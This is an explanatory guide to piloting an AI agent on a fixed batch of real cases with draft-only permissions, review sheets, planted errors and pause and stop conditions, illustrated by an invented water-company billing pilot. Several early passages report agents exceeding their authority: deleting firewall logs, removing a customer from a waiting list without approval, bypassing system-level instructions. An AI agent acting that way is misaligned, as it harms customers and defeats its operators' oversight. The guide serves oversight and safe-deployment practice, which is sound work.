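# Piloting an AI agent on a fixed batch of real cases: draft-only outputs, review sheets, source checks and stopping conditions

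## What a draft-only pilot on a fixed batch is

A draft-only pilot lets an organisation try an AI agent on real work before the agent can affect anyone. The agent reads the records of a real case and writes a draft. A person compares the draft with those records and decides what happens to it. The organisation does this for a set number of cases, say 20 to 30, and then decides whether to go further.

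Suppose a customer writes to her electricity supplier that it charged her twice in March. The agent opens her account, finds two payments in the log, reads the earlier letters and drafts a reply saying that the second payment settled an overdue February bill, so the supplier owes her no refund. It saves the draft in a folder. A member of staff compares the dates and amounts in the payment log and the February bill, then sends the reply, corrects it or throws it away. If the February bill belongs to another address, the staff member catches the mistake before the customer receives a reply.

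Some organisations already work in roughly this way, though without a fixed batch. The Money Advice Trust, the British charity that runs National Debtline, uses AI to draft the letters that confirm to clients what an adviser told them. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports that two pilots with advisers produced over 500 letters. More than 45% were ready to send unchanged, and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. SCVO's *Building Caddy an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Citizens Advice, where advisers put questions to an assistant named Caddy. Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources, and a supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser sees it. According to the British government's page on *Caddy*, 80% of the answers were good enough to pass on without revision.

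Both sets of figures come from the organisations behind the tools, and both count edits. When an adviser leaves a letter unchanged, the letter may be correct, or the adviser may have overlooked an error. Much of the design of a careful pilot is meant to distinguish these cases, which an edit rate cannot do.

### The terms

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, file access or email. Most current agents run on a large language model, as chatbots do, but an agent can also act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, uses an invented company to illustrate the danger. The company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. When someone asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall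 logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

A real incident followed within months. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about an agent that had taken unexpected actions, and advised people to review and approve what agents do. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

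*Draft-only* means that the agent can read records and write drafts, but cannot send, publish, pay or change a record. The organisation has to enforce these limits through permissions, by giving the agent's email account no right to send and its database account read-only access to customer records. Instructions alone are not enough because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. Even with these permissions withheld, a web search can send text from a customer's file outside the organisation, and a hostile instruction hidden in an incoming letter can distort the draft.

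A *case* is one complete item of real work, such as one customer dispute with its file. A *fixed batch* is a set of cases that the organisation defines before the run and does not change afterwards. If staff could drop cases after seeing poor drafts, the share of good drafts would rise even though the agent had not improved. With 20 to 30 cases, people can check every line of every draft, but a batch this small cannot rule out rare errors.

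The *configuration* is the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and source folders the agent runs with. It should stay the same for the whole batch, since otherwise the first ten drafts and the last ten come from different systems. This can be difficult. The British government's AI unit says in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* that its tools change constantly and that halting development for an evaluation is not always feasible or desirable. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites a broader objection by Rosenthal and colleagues that a single evaluation of a frozen model is increasingly unrealistic, because AI systems evolve after launch and users adapt them to local conditions. This is a strong objection to a trial that lasts half a year, but a weaker one to a batch that staff can finish in a week or two, because most teams could probably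 leave a system unchanged for that long. Even then, the result applies only to the configuration that produced it and may not hold for a new model version.

A *claim* is a single statement in a draft that someone can check against a *source record*, the original document or database entry it must agree with. In the electricity case, "the second payment settled the February bill" is a claim, and the payment log and the bill are its source records. The *checker* is the person who reviews each draft, decides whether the organisation may use it, and completes a *review sheet*, a form with the same questions for every draft. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents show where the key parts of a response came from, which helps the checker find the source record faster. The checker still has to open the record, because the reference may be wrong.

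A *material error* is one that would have harmed someone or changed a decision if the organisation had used the draft as written. Refusing a refund that the supplier owes would count, but a clumsy sentence would not. A *planted error* is one that the organisers put into a draft on purpose to measure how many errors checkers catch. This helps address the doubt about the edit rates above, because a clean review sheet is some evidence that a draft is sound if checkers find nine of ten planted errors, but very little if they find only three.

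A *pause condition* is an observable event that halts the run until a named person has investigated and allowed a restart. A *stop condition* is an observable event that ends the pilot.

### The stages of a trial

A draft-only pilot usually sits in the middle of a longer sequence.

| Stage | Cases | Who sees the output | What the stage can show for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on old or synthetic cases | Closed or invented files | The test team | Whether the agent can do the task at all |
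| Silent trial | Live cases as they arrive | The test team, but not the people handling the cases | Whether the agent copes with current files, gaps and delays |
| Draft-only pilot | A fixed batch of real cases | Checkers, before anything goes out | What people do with the drafts, how long checking takes and what they miss |
| Live use with review | Incoming cases of an agreed kind | A person who approves each output | Whether checking stays careful under daily volume; errors too rare for a small batch |
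| Live use with sampling | Incoming cases of an agreed kind | A person who checks only some outputs | Whether sample checks find errors early enough to repair them |

Organisations divide the path differently. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) lists four steps for medical agents: validation on old data from elsewhere, silent testing, controlled studies of the workflow, and surveillance after launch. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators expand an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reduce both when the agent fails.

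Most of the experience with the early stages comes from medicine, particularly from the *silent trial*, in which the AI runs on live cases but the people handling them do not see its outputs. It is also called a silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*). *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why hospitals run these trials. It tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds of infants and predicts which children will need surgery for an obstruction. The model is a classifier, not an agent, but the lesson also applies to agents.

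The model scored 0.90 on old images, on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every obstructed kidney above every unobstructed one and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients, whose clinicians treated them as usual without seeing the predictions. The score fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model marked all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

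The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the old data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main problem was the image format. The old images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Converting the new images to JPEGs before running the model raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Another test on the old images could not have exposed the problem, because they were all processed JPEGs. An agent that has only worked on tidy closed files may fail in the same way when a live file contains a scanned letter or lacks last week's payment.

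Silent trials have become more common, but there is no agreed way to run one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered work from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it identified. The evaluations came from 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology. The review found that researchers differ widely in what they call the method, how they describe it and why they use it. Nearly all the papers reported technical scores. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was true in the clinic, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, on tools that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, found silent evaluations lasting from two weeks to ten months.

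Lana Tikhomirov, the scoping review's corresponding author, called the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). No formal guidelines existed then, though an international project, CANAIRI, was working on some. For a draft-only pilot, the finding about verification matters most. An organisation that counts accepted drafts but never compares them with source records would repeat the most common weakness of the medical trials.

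A silent trial, even a well-run one, also cannot directly show that the tool saves work or shortens reporting times, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, because nobody who handles the cases sees the output. Those questions belong to a later stage, where people use the output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* calls this stage a workflow pilot and includes in it questions such as whether clinicians understand the output and why they override it. A draft-only pilot is a stage of this kind.

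A draft-only pilot also introduces a new risk, automation bias, which is people's tendency to lean on a machine's answer when they see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid its system's outputs from radiologists in the British health service, which removed that risk from its evaluation. A draft-only pilot is the first stage at which anyone can measure it.

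*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses "shadow mode" to mean that an agent runs on real inputs while the system blocks external writes and irreversible actions. This meaning doesn't specify who reads the agent's output, so a draft-only pilot would qualify, although it would not count as a shadow trial in the medical sense.

A small organisation can skip the silent trial and go straight to drafts, since current cases will have their own gaps and late documents. But faults in the supply of records and faults in the checking will then appear together, and staff may find it hard to tell which spoiled a draft.

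### What current templates ask for

OpenAI publishes forms for tests of this kind on its training site, OpenAI Academy. Its *AI workflow test brief* (2026), dated 13 August, is a one-page form for getting a test approved. It has separate lines for what the workflow may read, what it may write, and what it may share or publish, and the line on writing distinguishes draft destinations from live ones. On the form for a draft-only pilot, the agent may read named folders, write to a drafts folder and share nothing. Other lines list the data that are off limits and the actions that need a person's approval first.

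The brief then sets out when to continue, when to pause and investigate, and when to stop. Its final check requires these rules to be observable, so "pause if a draft names the wrong customer" would pass but "pause if quality drops" would not. The brief also includes the line "Only [role] may restart the test." Without it, the decision to restart can fall to whoever is under the most pressure to finish. At the end, a named sponsor expands, revises or stops the workflow.

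OpenAI's *AI workflow PRD and test case generator* (7 July 2026) gives an AI agent instructions for turning a workflow's design into a product requirements document (PRD) and test cases. Each requirement takes the form "when this condition holds, the workflow must do that", and the tests also list prohibited behaviour. The expected behaviour has to be written down before anyone reviews an output, because a fluent draft can easily persuade its reader that it contains what she would have written herself. The electricity supplier, for example, would write down beforehand that the reply must give the dates of both payments and must not promise a refund. The tests must include routine cases, meaningful variations, cases with missing or ambiguous information, and at least one case that is sensitive, urgent, high-stakes or out of scope. OpenAI's *Activator Labs 101 participant workbook* (2026) adds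 a good question for this step, which is what the workflow must never guess.

The forms omit some things that a pilot on a fixed batch needs. The brief defines a test by its users and duration but has no line for the number of cases. The generator selects cases for coverage and accepts synthetic ones. This suits the first stage in the table better than the third, because a batch chosen to include every awkward type of case will not resemble an ordinary week's intake. The brief has a line for the reviewer's name, but neither form has instructions for comparing a draft with its records.

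OpenAI, which recommends these forms, sells systems of the kind under test and gives no results showing that such tests catch more errors than looser ones. Bodies with nothing to sell recommend much the same. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from Singapore's digital ministry, asks organisations to limit what agents can do and to define checkpoints for human approval. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* tells hospitals to set criteria for success, suspension and stopping before local testing. This agreement makes the advice more plausible, but only measured trials can show whether it works.

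Anyone who fills in such a form still has four questions to answer. Which cases go into the batch, and who picks them? How does a checker compare a draft with its records, and how many errors does the checker miss? Which events stop the run, and can staff stop it in time? And what may follow a good result: another batch, a wider range of cases, or an agent that sends its own replies?

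## An invented pilot of 24 billing disputes, from protocol to decision

The water company in this example is invented, as are its customers, records and results. The task is ordinary, since utilities already buy software that drafts replies to customers. Kraken's *Supercharge your service*, a page advertising one such product, claims the tool drafts 60% of clients' outbound emails and that staff send 89% of the drafts without revisions.

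About six households a day write to the company to dispute a bill. A clerk typically needs 16 minutes to read the account and answer. The head of customer service wants to know whether an AI agent could write the first draft of the reply, so she sponsors a pilot and the billing team leader runs it. The agent has already passed tests on closed files. Before it receives any live disputes, the team leader writes a protocol and the sponsor signs it.

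### Choosing the disputes

The batch consists of the next 24 disputes, in order of arrival, that meet these criteria:

- The customer is a household with a water meter.
- The dispute concerns the amount of a bill, a payment, a charge or a credit.
- It arrives by email or web form.
- The form mentions no death or legal claim, and the customer is not on the company's register of people who need extra support.

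A clerk outside the pilot team applies the criteria before the agent opens the file. She looks only at the form or email, and logs every dispute she excludes, along with the reason. Nobody may swap one case for another. If a customer withdraws a complaint or settles it by phone, the case stays in the batch and counts as withdrawn.

Small clinical trials face a similar choice. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) gives guidance on reporting randomised pilot trials, which prepare for larger ones. It asks researchers to explain how they found their participants, so that readers can judge how widely the results apply. One of its examples is a trial that recruited 31 sequential eligible patients with Huntington's disease. The water company's log lets readers make the same judgement about its pilot. If the criteria turned away half of all disputes, the company couldn't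 tell from the 24 drafts, even if all were perfect, how well the agent would handle that half.

The team leader could instead choose cases by type, for example four each of estimated readings, leaks, missed payments, house moves, faulty meters and disputed charges. The team would then learn something about every type. But house moves would fill a sixth of the batch even if they caused only one dispute in fifty. The team could weight the results to correct for this, but four cases are too few to give a useful figure for any one type. Choosing by type also lets someone pick the easier of two leak disputes.

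Consecutive selection can miss rare kinds of dispute. A kind that makes up one in fifty disputes will more likely than not be missing from 24 cases. The company therefore tests rare kinds separately, on closed files and made-up ones, and keeps those results out of the batch's figures.

The choice of checkers also matters. Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, warn that trial teams who pilot in their own enthusiastic hospitals may overestimate recruitment elsewhere. They describe a lung surgery trial, VIOLET, that deliberately chose five pilot centres with differing research experience. The water company likewise takes two clerks from the ordinary rota as checkers, one with nine years' service and one who joined this spring.

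The pilot uses 24 cases because its two reviewers can check every line of that many drafts in about a week. *How to … Do Feasibility, Acceptability and Potential Effectiveness Studies*, guidance for research on training health professionals, cites recommendations of about 12 participants for essential information and 20 to 50 for more precise estimates. Those numbers come from a different field, and the guidance gives no universally accepted size.

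### Permissions for draft-only work

| Resource | What the agent may do | What its account cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed account: bills, payment log, meter readings, letters | Read, while the case is open | Change an entry or open another customer's account |
| Tariff schedules and billing procedures | Read | Edit or add files |
| Drafts folder | Save a new draft | Change or delete an earlier draft |
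| Email, case system and payment system | Nothing | Send a reply, close a dispute or issue a credit |
| The web | Nothing | Search or open a page |

The agent has access to one account at a time. If a customer's letter contains a hostile instruction, the agent may still write a bad draft, but it cannot copy another customer's details into the draft.

Before the first case, the IT security lead logs in with the agent's credentials and tries to send an email, post a credit of £1 and open an account not assigned to the agent. Each attempt must fail. The test takes an hour and is much better evidence of what the agent can do than a settings page, because an old group membership can give it permissions that nobody remembers granting.

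The checker sends the approved reply under her own login and posts any credit promised in it. OpenAI's test brief has a line for where the team keeps source links, versions, approvals, changes, errors and overrides. The company keeps all of these in one restricted folder and sets a date for deleting the customer data in it.

### The fixed-batch rule

The team leader labels the starting configuration A and saves a full record of it. Any change to the configuration ends the batch, even if the change is an improvement or the supplier made it.

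This rule is hard to keep. By the second day, a clerk has noticed that every draft opens with the same stiff apology. The team leader could fix that in a minute, but the clerk puts it on a list for later. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, suggest a similar "lessons learned" document for clinical pilots, listing the problems, the attempted solutions and whether they worked.

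Clinical guidance is more permissive about changes. Eldridge and colleagues say researchers should be able to modify a pilot's methods when a problem appears, provided they document the change and the reason. They cite a trial of early surgery in which researchers noticed, after 11 patients, that people in the comparison group were also getting early surgery. The team changed the point at which it assigned patients to groups and continued. That makes sense for a pilot that prepares for a larger trial, because the larger trial will measure the treatment's effect. The water company plans no larger trial, so these 24 cases are its evidence. It allows documented changes to how the pilot is run, such as the time of the checkers' daily meeting, but no changes to the agent.

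The rule also means that once staff have used a case to repair the agent, they cannot use it to test the repaired agent. If a draft gives the wrong price for water and someone adds the correct price to the instructions, the agent will get that case right but may go wrong again when the price changes. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out the extreme case, in which a lookup table of answers could achieve 100% accuracy on many of the test sets researchers use for agents.

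Results from a set as small as 24 cases can be misleading. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a panel of three AI agents to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and had a program rewrite the agents' instructions after analyzing their failures. One rewrite raised the score on the 24 development cases from 15 to 16 but lowered the score on 120 unseen cases from 53.3% to 50.8%. Another rewrite also scored 16 on the development cases, so those scores could not distinguish the two, but it raised the score on the unseen cases to 59.2%.

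Ji calls the work exploratory. Repeated runs with the original instructions differed by about 3.3 points, so the fall of 2.5 points may be due to chance. The gap of 8.3 points between the two rewrites is less likely to be.

Other researchers have studied programs that automatically revise an agent's *harness*, the instructions, tools and code around the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) revised harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on 34 unseen ones. Scores on the unseen tasks changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points, although the same method had clearly raised scores on the tasks used to make the revisions. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes an average of 89% of the gain from such revision to overfitting, in which the harness adapts to peculiarities of the test. Some of the revised harnesses contained ready-made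 solutions, and the most extreme no longer called the language model. A team leader who edits one instruction makes far fewer attempts than an automatic search, so overfitting probably inflates a pilot's results less.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best argument for reusing cases. A language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest, and each run tested 200 rounds of changes on the same examples. With 2,000 examples, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Yet keeping whichever change scored best improved the program by 7.04 percentage points, about as much as the researchers' own safer method (7.02). The program therefore improved despite the reuse, although the score became an unreliable guide to which changes had helped.

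Their safer method lets a team reuse an evaluation set if whoever proposes changes learns only whether each change was accepted. A pilot cannot meet that condition because its staff read every draft.

The protocol requires a fresh batch of 24 disputes after any change to the agent. Reserving eight of the original 24 for testing repairs would make the score too sensitive to a single case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that with four to eight reserved cases, one case moves the score by 12 to 25 percentage points, and its developers reserve none when they have fewer than 20 cases in all.

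Even a fresh batch can share peculiarities with the old one, a problem that *Harness-Delta Attribution* found in the reserved questions of some standard tests. Two batches from the same summer will mostly contain disputes about the same quarterly bills, so they cannot show how the agent will perform when prices change next April.

### The review sheet

The checker records each claim from the draft on the sheet and opens its source record. If she cannot find a source, she marks a mismatch. Because a line-by-line check cannot reveal omissions, she then compares the draft with a list of what a reply must contain: the reason for the bill, any sum owed, the date of payment, the customer's options and how to complain.

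The team leader defines severity in advance. An error is material if the draft gives a wrong sum or deadline, refuses something the company owes, promises something the company cannot do or reveals another customer's data. Other errors are minor. If the checker merely prefers different wording, she records the edit but no error, so that style preferences don't make the agent look inaccurate.

The sheet below is for case 5 of the first batch. A customer complains that her £337.00 bill for April to June is about twice what she expected. The company had estimated her meter reading. The agent's draft apologises and offers a credit.

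| Claim or omission | Source location | Match? | Severity | Edit made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill used an estimated reading of 1,279 | Bill of 6 July, page 1 | Match | None | None |
| The meter reader recorded 1,234 on 30 June | Meter log, 30 June | Match | None | None |
| The company charged for 45 cubic metres too many | Bill, page 1; meter log | Match | None | None |
| The customer will receive a credit of £162.00 | Current tariff schedule, page 3 | Mismatch: £189.00 | Material | Sum corrected |
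| The corrected bill is £148.00 after the credit, but the draft gives £175.00 | Bill, page 2; tariff schedule | Mismatch | Material, same cause | Sum corrected |
| The credit will reach the account within 10 working days | Credit procedure, section 4 | Match | None | None |
| Omission: the customer may ask for a bank refund instead | Refund policy, section 2 | Missing | Minor | Sentence added |

**Minutes spent:** 11. **Decision:** do not use as written; the checker sends a corrected reply.

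The credit is wrong because the agent used last year's price. From 1 April the company charges £4.20 per cubic metre, up from £3.60. Both meter readings and the volume of 45 cubic metres are right, and the agent correctly multiplied 45 by £3.60 to get £162.00, so a checker who only repeats the calculation will miss the error. The customer expected an argument and would probably accept the credit, though it is £27.00 less than she is owed.

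To catch the error, the checker has to open the current tariff schedule or work out the price from the bill, where £315.00 for 75 cubic metres comes to £4.20 per cubic metre. The remaining £22.00 is a standing charge, which does not depend on the reading.

The two wrong sums in case 5 have the same cause, and the case adds only one to the total because the company counts drafts with a material error. Counting claims instead would let a single long letter dominate the result. Nobody has validated this home-made form, unlike some instruments that researchers use for hospital summaries. Its main advantage is that anyone can later reopen the listed records and repeat the check.

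### When the run pauses or stops

The company follows OpenAI's brief in reserving a pause for a recoverable concern and a stop for a material risk or failure.

| Event | Effect | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers find a second material error in the batch | Pause | Head of customer service, after a written account of the cause |
| A draft contains another customer's data | Pause | Data protection officer |
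| The agent tries to use a file or system outside its permissions | Pause | IT security lead |
| The payment log or meter log is more than a day out of date | Pause | Billing team leader |
| Six drafts are waiting for a checker | Pause | Billing team leader |
| Checkers find a third material error in the batch | Stop | Nobody |
| A fault returns after a repair and causes another pause | Stop | Nobody |
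| A reply or account change goes through without a checker's approval | Stop | Nobody |

After a stop, the company would have to write and approve a new pilot. During a pause, the agent receives no cases and clerks answer the waiting customers themselves. The run then resumes with the next case, unless the investigation leads to a change in the agent, which ends the batch.

The run pauses after two material errors rather than one, because any agent may fail once and the team would learn little about the rest of the work if it stopped at every error. That threshold is a judgement, and a company that drafts letters about disconnection might choose one. A single leak of another customer's data does pause the run, since it means the permissions have failed. The number of waiting drafts is limited because checkers are likely to skim when drafts pile up.

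Small clinical pilots rarely set criteria for early stopping, as Eldridge and colleagues note. The company has more reason to set them, because it sees each result within a day and only a checker can stop an error from reaching a customer. When clinical trials do set stopping criteria, meeting them may lead to a review rather than automatically end the trial. Avery and colleagues describe NERVES, a trial of sciatica treatments, whose committee agreed that if more than half of the injection group switched to surgery, it would examine why and consider stopping. The company's pauses work the same way.

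All of this depends on the agent halting when someone tells it to. The IT security lead checks this before the first case by disabling the agent's account while the agent is writing a draft.

### Batch one: a pause at case 9

The first four drafts contain no material error. Case 5 produces the £162.00 credit. The checker corrects it, and the run continues.

In case 9, a faulty meter added 20 cubic metres to a bill. The draft again uses £3.60 per cubic metre and offers £72.00, when the customer should receive £84.00. This is the second material error, so the team leader disables the agent's account and the clerks take over the remaining disputes.

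He finds the cause the same afternoon. The tariff folder contains last year's schedule as well as the current one, because clerks still need the old prices for disputes about bills up to 31 March. The two documents have almost the same wording. Only three of the nine drafts needed a price, and the agent used the wrong schedule in two of them. An overall figure of two errors in nine drafts makes the agent look much better at disputes that need a price than it is.

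The earlier tests had missed the fault because all the closed files concerned bills from before April, when £3.60 was the right price.

Real systems make this mistake too. Many agents find documents by retrieval, in which software returns the stored passages closest in meaning to a question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60 days. Both versions are almost equally close to a question about the policy, so the software cannot determine which one applies unless it also uses dates. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes the same problem in software manuals, where a question about one version of a program returns passages about earlier and later ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG's search method, which keeps track of versions, raised accuracy from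 58% to 90% on a set of such questions.

The water company makes a simpler fix, configuration B, by changing the agent's instructions. The agent must now find the dates of the disputed bill first, open only the schedule that covers those dates and name that schedule beside every sum. If a bill runs across 1 April, the agent must hand the case back to a clerk.

The team leader reruns all nine cases, including the seven without material errors, because a repair can damage something that used to work. For this reason, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the full set of tests after each change to an agent's instructions. It also recommends keeping every version with an explanation of what changed. Configuration B gets all nine sums right and hands back three made-up bills that run across 1 April. These results show that the repair works on the cases that prompted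 it. That is enough to justify testing it on a fresh batch, but the rerun can't substitute for that test.

The head of customer service reads the account of the cause and allows a restart. The final report still lists batch one as nine drafts with two material errors, separately from the results of batch two, which come from a different configuration. If the company left out bad batches and kept testing, it would eventually get a good one by luck. Sun and colleagues list repeated testing among the causes of false acceptance, and it misleads even when every test uses fresh data. The protocol therefore allows at most three batches under one approval.

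### Batch two: 24 drafts and four planted errors

In August the screening clerk goes through 31 disputes to find 24 that meet the criteria. The run finishes without a pause.

| Result | Drafts |
|---|---|
| Usable unchanged | 15 |
| Usable after minor edits | 7 |
| Material error | 1 |
| Correctly handed back to a clerk | 1 |

Four of the minor edits add the option of a bank refund, which the agent still tends to leave out. Two replace the name of a department that no longer exists, and one corrects the date of an earlier letter. All eight drafts that needed a price used the right one.

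The material error is in case 17. A customer disputed a £15 charge for late payment on a bill due on 31 July. The payment log shows that the bank received her payment on 30 July and a clerk posted it to the account on 3 August. The agent treated the posting date as the payment date and drafted a refusal. The checker noticed the earlier date in the other column and cancelled the charge. A checker who looked only for a payment on 3 August would have found one and marked a match.

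In case 11, the customer's form disputes a bill for an empty house, but an attached letter says that the account holder has died. The screening clerk had seen only the form. The agent wrote no reply and saved a note explaining why, as its instructions require. The case stays in the batch because removing it would hide that the screening lets such cases through.

The team leader also adds four drafts with planted errors to the checkers' queue. He bases them on closed disputes and attaches them to dummy accounts with a company email address, so that an approved draft cannot reach a customer. The checkers know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones or how many. Those drafts contain:

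- a meter reading with two digits the wrong way round
- a credit at last year's price
- a payment credited to the wrong bill
- an offer to pay by instalments that leaves out the condition that one missed payment cancels the plan

The checkers catch the reading, the credit and the payment. They approve the instalment offer.

The checkers missed a planted error, so they may also have missed a real one in the 22 replies they passed. Four planted errors are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and people who expect planted errors probably check more carefully than they would in normal work. The checker who missed the error had verified every sentence in the instalment offer but had not gone through the list of required contents, so the team leader knows which step to look at.

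Checking and correcting a draft took 9 minutes in the median case, against 16 minutes for a reply written from scratch.

### Proceed, amend or stop

The sponsor now has to decide what the results justify. She uses criteria in the protocol, which she approved before batch one so that she couldn't fit the standard to the results. The company took the format from clinical trials, for which Avery and colleagues recommend a traffic-light system over a simple choice between continuing and stopping. Green means that no problem threatens the main trial, amber means that the team can fix the problems, and red means that it can't.

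Researchers usually attach numbers to the colours. *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes*, which describes STARFISH, a British trial for sudden hearing loss, allows green only if recruitment is full, adherence to treatment is at least 90% and the dropout rate is under 5%. Any red result sends the trial to its steering committee and funder.

| Criterion | Proceed | Amend | Stop | Batch two | Judgement |
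|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | 0 | 1–2 | 3 or more | 1 | Amend |
| Drafts usable unchanged or after minor edits | 20 or more | 14–19 | 13 or fewer | 22 | Proceed |
| Cases the agent answered but should have handed back | 0 | 1 | 2 or more | 0 | Proceed |
| Planted errors caught, out of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 or fewer | 3 | Amend |
| Median minutes to check and correct | 10 or fewer | 11–16 | More than 16 | 9 | Proceed |

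A table like this only works if staff collect the data for every row. In *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)*, the researchers could not judge whether carers had used the programme at home, because too few had filled in their logs. In the same trial, 39% of the patients screened were eligible, just below the green threshold of 40%, but only 11% of eligible patients agreed to take part, far below the red limit of 20%. The colours make it harder to focus on the near miss in eligibility and overlook the low uptake.

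There is a reasonable case for proceeding to live use with review. A person would still approve every reply, the only material error never reached a customer, and 22 of 24 drafts were usable. Eldridge and colleagues also regard such criteria as guidelines in many pilots, because a small study can miss a threshold by chance. In one of their examples, researchers wanted half of the family medicine groups they contacted to join, but only 24% did. The researchers concluded that the trial was still possible but the plan needed changes.

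Clinical trials also show the risk of being lenient about missed criteria. Avery and colleagues describe a Sheffield trial of exercise support that missed its progression criteria, went ahead with a modified design and later closed early because it could not recruit and keep enough participants. The COMMANDO trial, which tested a computerised scale that gives obese children feedback on how they eat, met none of its criteria and stopped after the pilot.

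The water company's two amber results are more serious together than separately, because the agent still occasionally makes an error that costs a customer money and the checkers do not catch every error. Mellor and colleagues advise against judging each criterion in isolation for this reason, though they also mention a simpler rule under which the worst result decides. Here both approaches lead to the same decision.

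The sponsor chooses to amend. Under its new instructions, the agent must use the date the bank received a payment and mention the bank refund whenever it offers a credit. The checkers must tick off the list of required contents before they approve a draft. These changes create configuration C, which requires a third batch of 24 new disputes, with four new planted errors and the same permissions. Avery and colleagues likewise note that a modified trial may need a further pilot period to show that it meets its criteria.

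The third batch is the last under the current approval. The sponsor also asks for the supplier's price before it begins, because Mellor and colleagues distinguish whether a team can go ahead from whether it will. With about five eligible disputes a day and seven minutes saved on each, the agent would free roughly 35 minutes of staff time a day. Even if the third batch meets every criterion, she may decide that the time saved is not worth the price.

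## What a batch of 24 cases can and cannot show

In the water company's second batch, one of the 24 drafts (about 4%) contained a material error. Those disputes are already closed, and the sponsor wants to know how often the same agent would go wrong over the next thousand. A few formulas give a plausible range for that future error rate, assuming that cases are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of a material error. Real disputes rarely fit these assumptions, and a batch of similar disputes is less informative than the formulas suggest.

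### The chance of seeing a fault at least once

Suppose a fault spoils a share *p* of drafts. One draft escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all *n* drafts in a batch escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault in one draft in twenty, 0.95²⁴ is 0.29, so a batch of 24 will show it 71% of the time.

| Share of drafts with the fault | 20 cases | 24 cases | 30 cases | 100 cases |
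|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 92% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 64% | 71% | 79% | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 38% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 21% | 26% | 63% |

These figures assume that checkers recognise the fault when it appears. If they catch only three errors in four, the 71% drops to 60%.

Viechtbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies*, turn the question round and ask how many participants a pilot needs. If γ is the confidence the organisers want, the answer is:

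n = ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − p)

For a problem that affects 5% of cases, the formula gives 58.4 at 95% confidence, so the pilot needs 59 cases. The pilot needs 29 cases if the problem affects 10% of cases and 299 if it affects 1%.

The best argument for a batch of 20 to 30 cases is that it will probably expose any fault common enough to make the agent a nuisance. But according to the formula, with 24 cases the company can be 95% confident of seeing a fault only if it affects about 12% of drafts or more. To be as confident of seeing a fault that affects 1% of drafts, the company would have to collect eligible disputes for about 60 working days, at five a day, and spend some 45 hours checking drafts.

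People who copy the answer from the well-known example can easily forget that its 5% is a choice. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey in Palestine, used the formula to set the size of its questionnaire pilot at 59. It describes the 5% as the problem probability or the significance level, but these are separate quantities. The problem probability is the frequency of the rarest problem the pilot is meant to catch, and the significance level is the risk of missing that problem. A pilot with 59 participants still has a 30% chance of missing a problem that affects one person in fifty.

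### What no errors, or one error, can rule out

If a batch of n cases contains no material errors, the same formula gives an upper limit for the error rate p. At that limit, a clean batch would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 24 cases the limit is 11.7%, so a clean batch is compatible with an agent that makes a material error in almost one draft in eight.

In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a shortcut called the *rule of three*. If an event doesn't occur in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n. The rule works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. For 24 cases it gives 12.5%, slightly above the exact figure.

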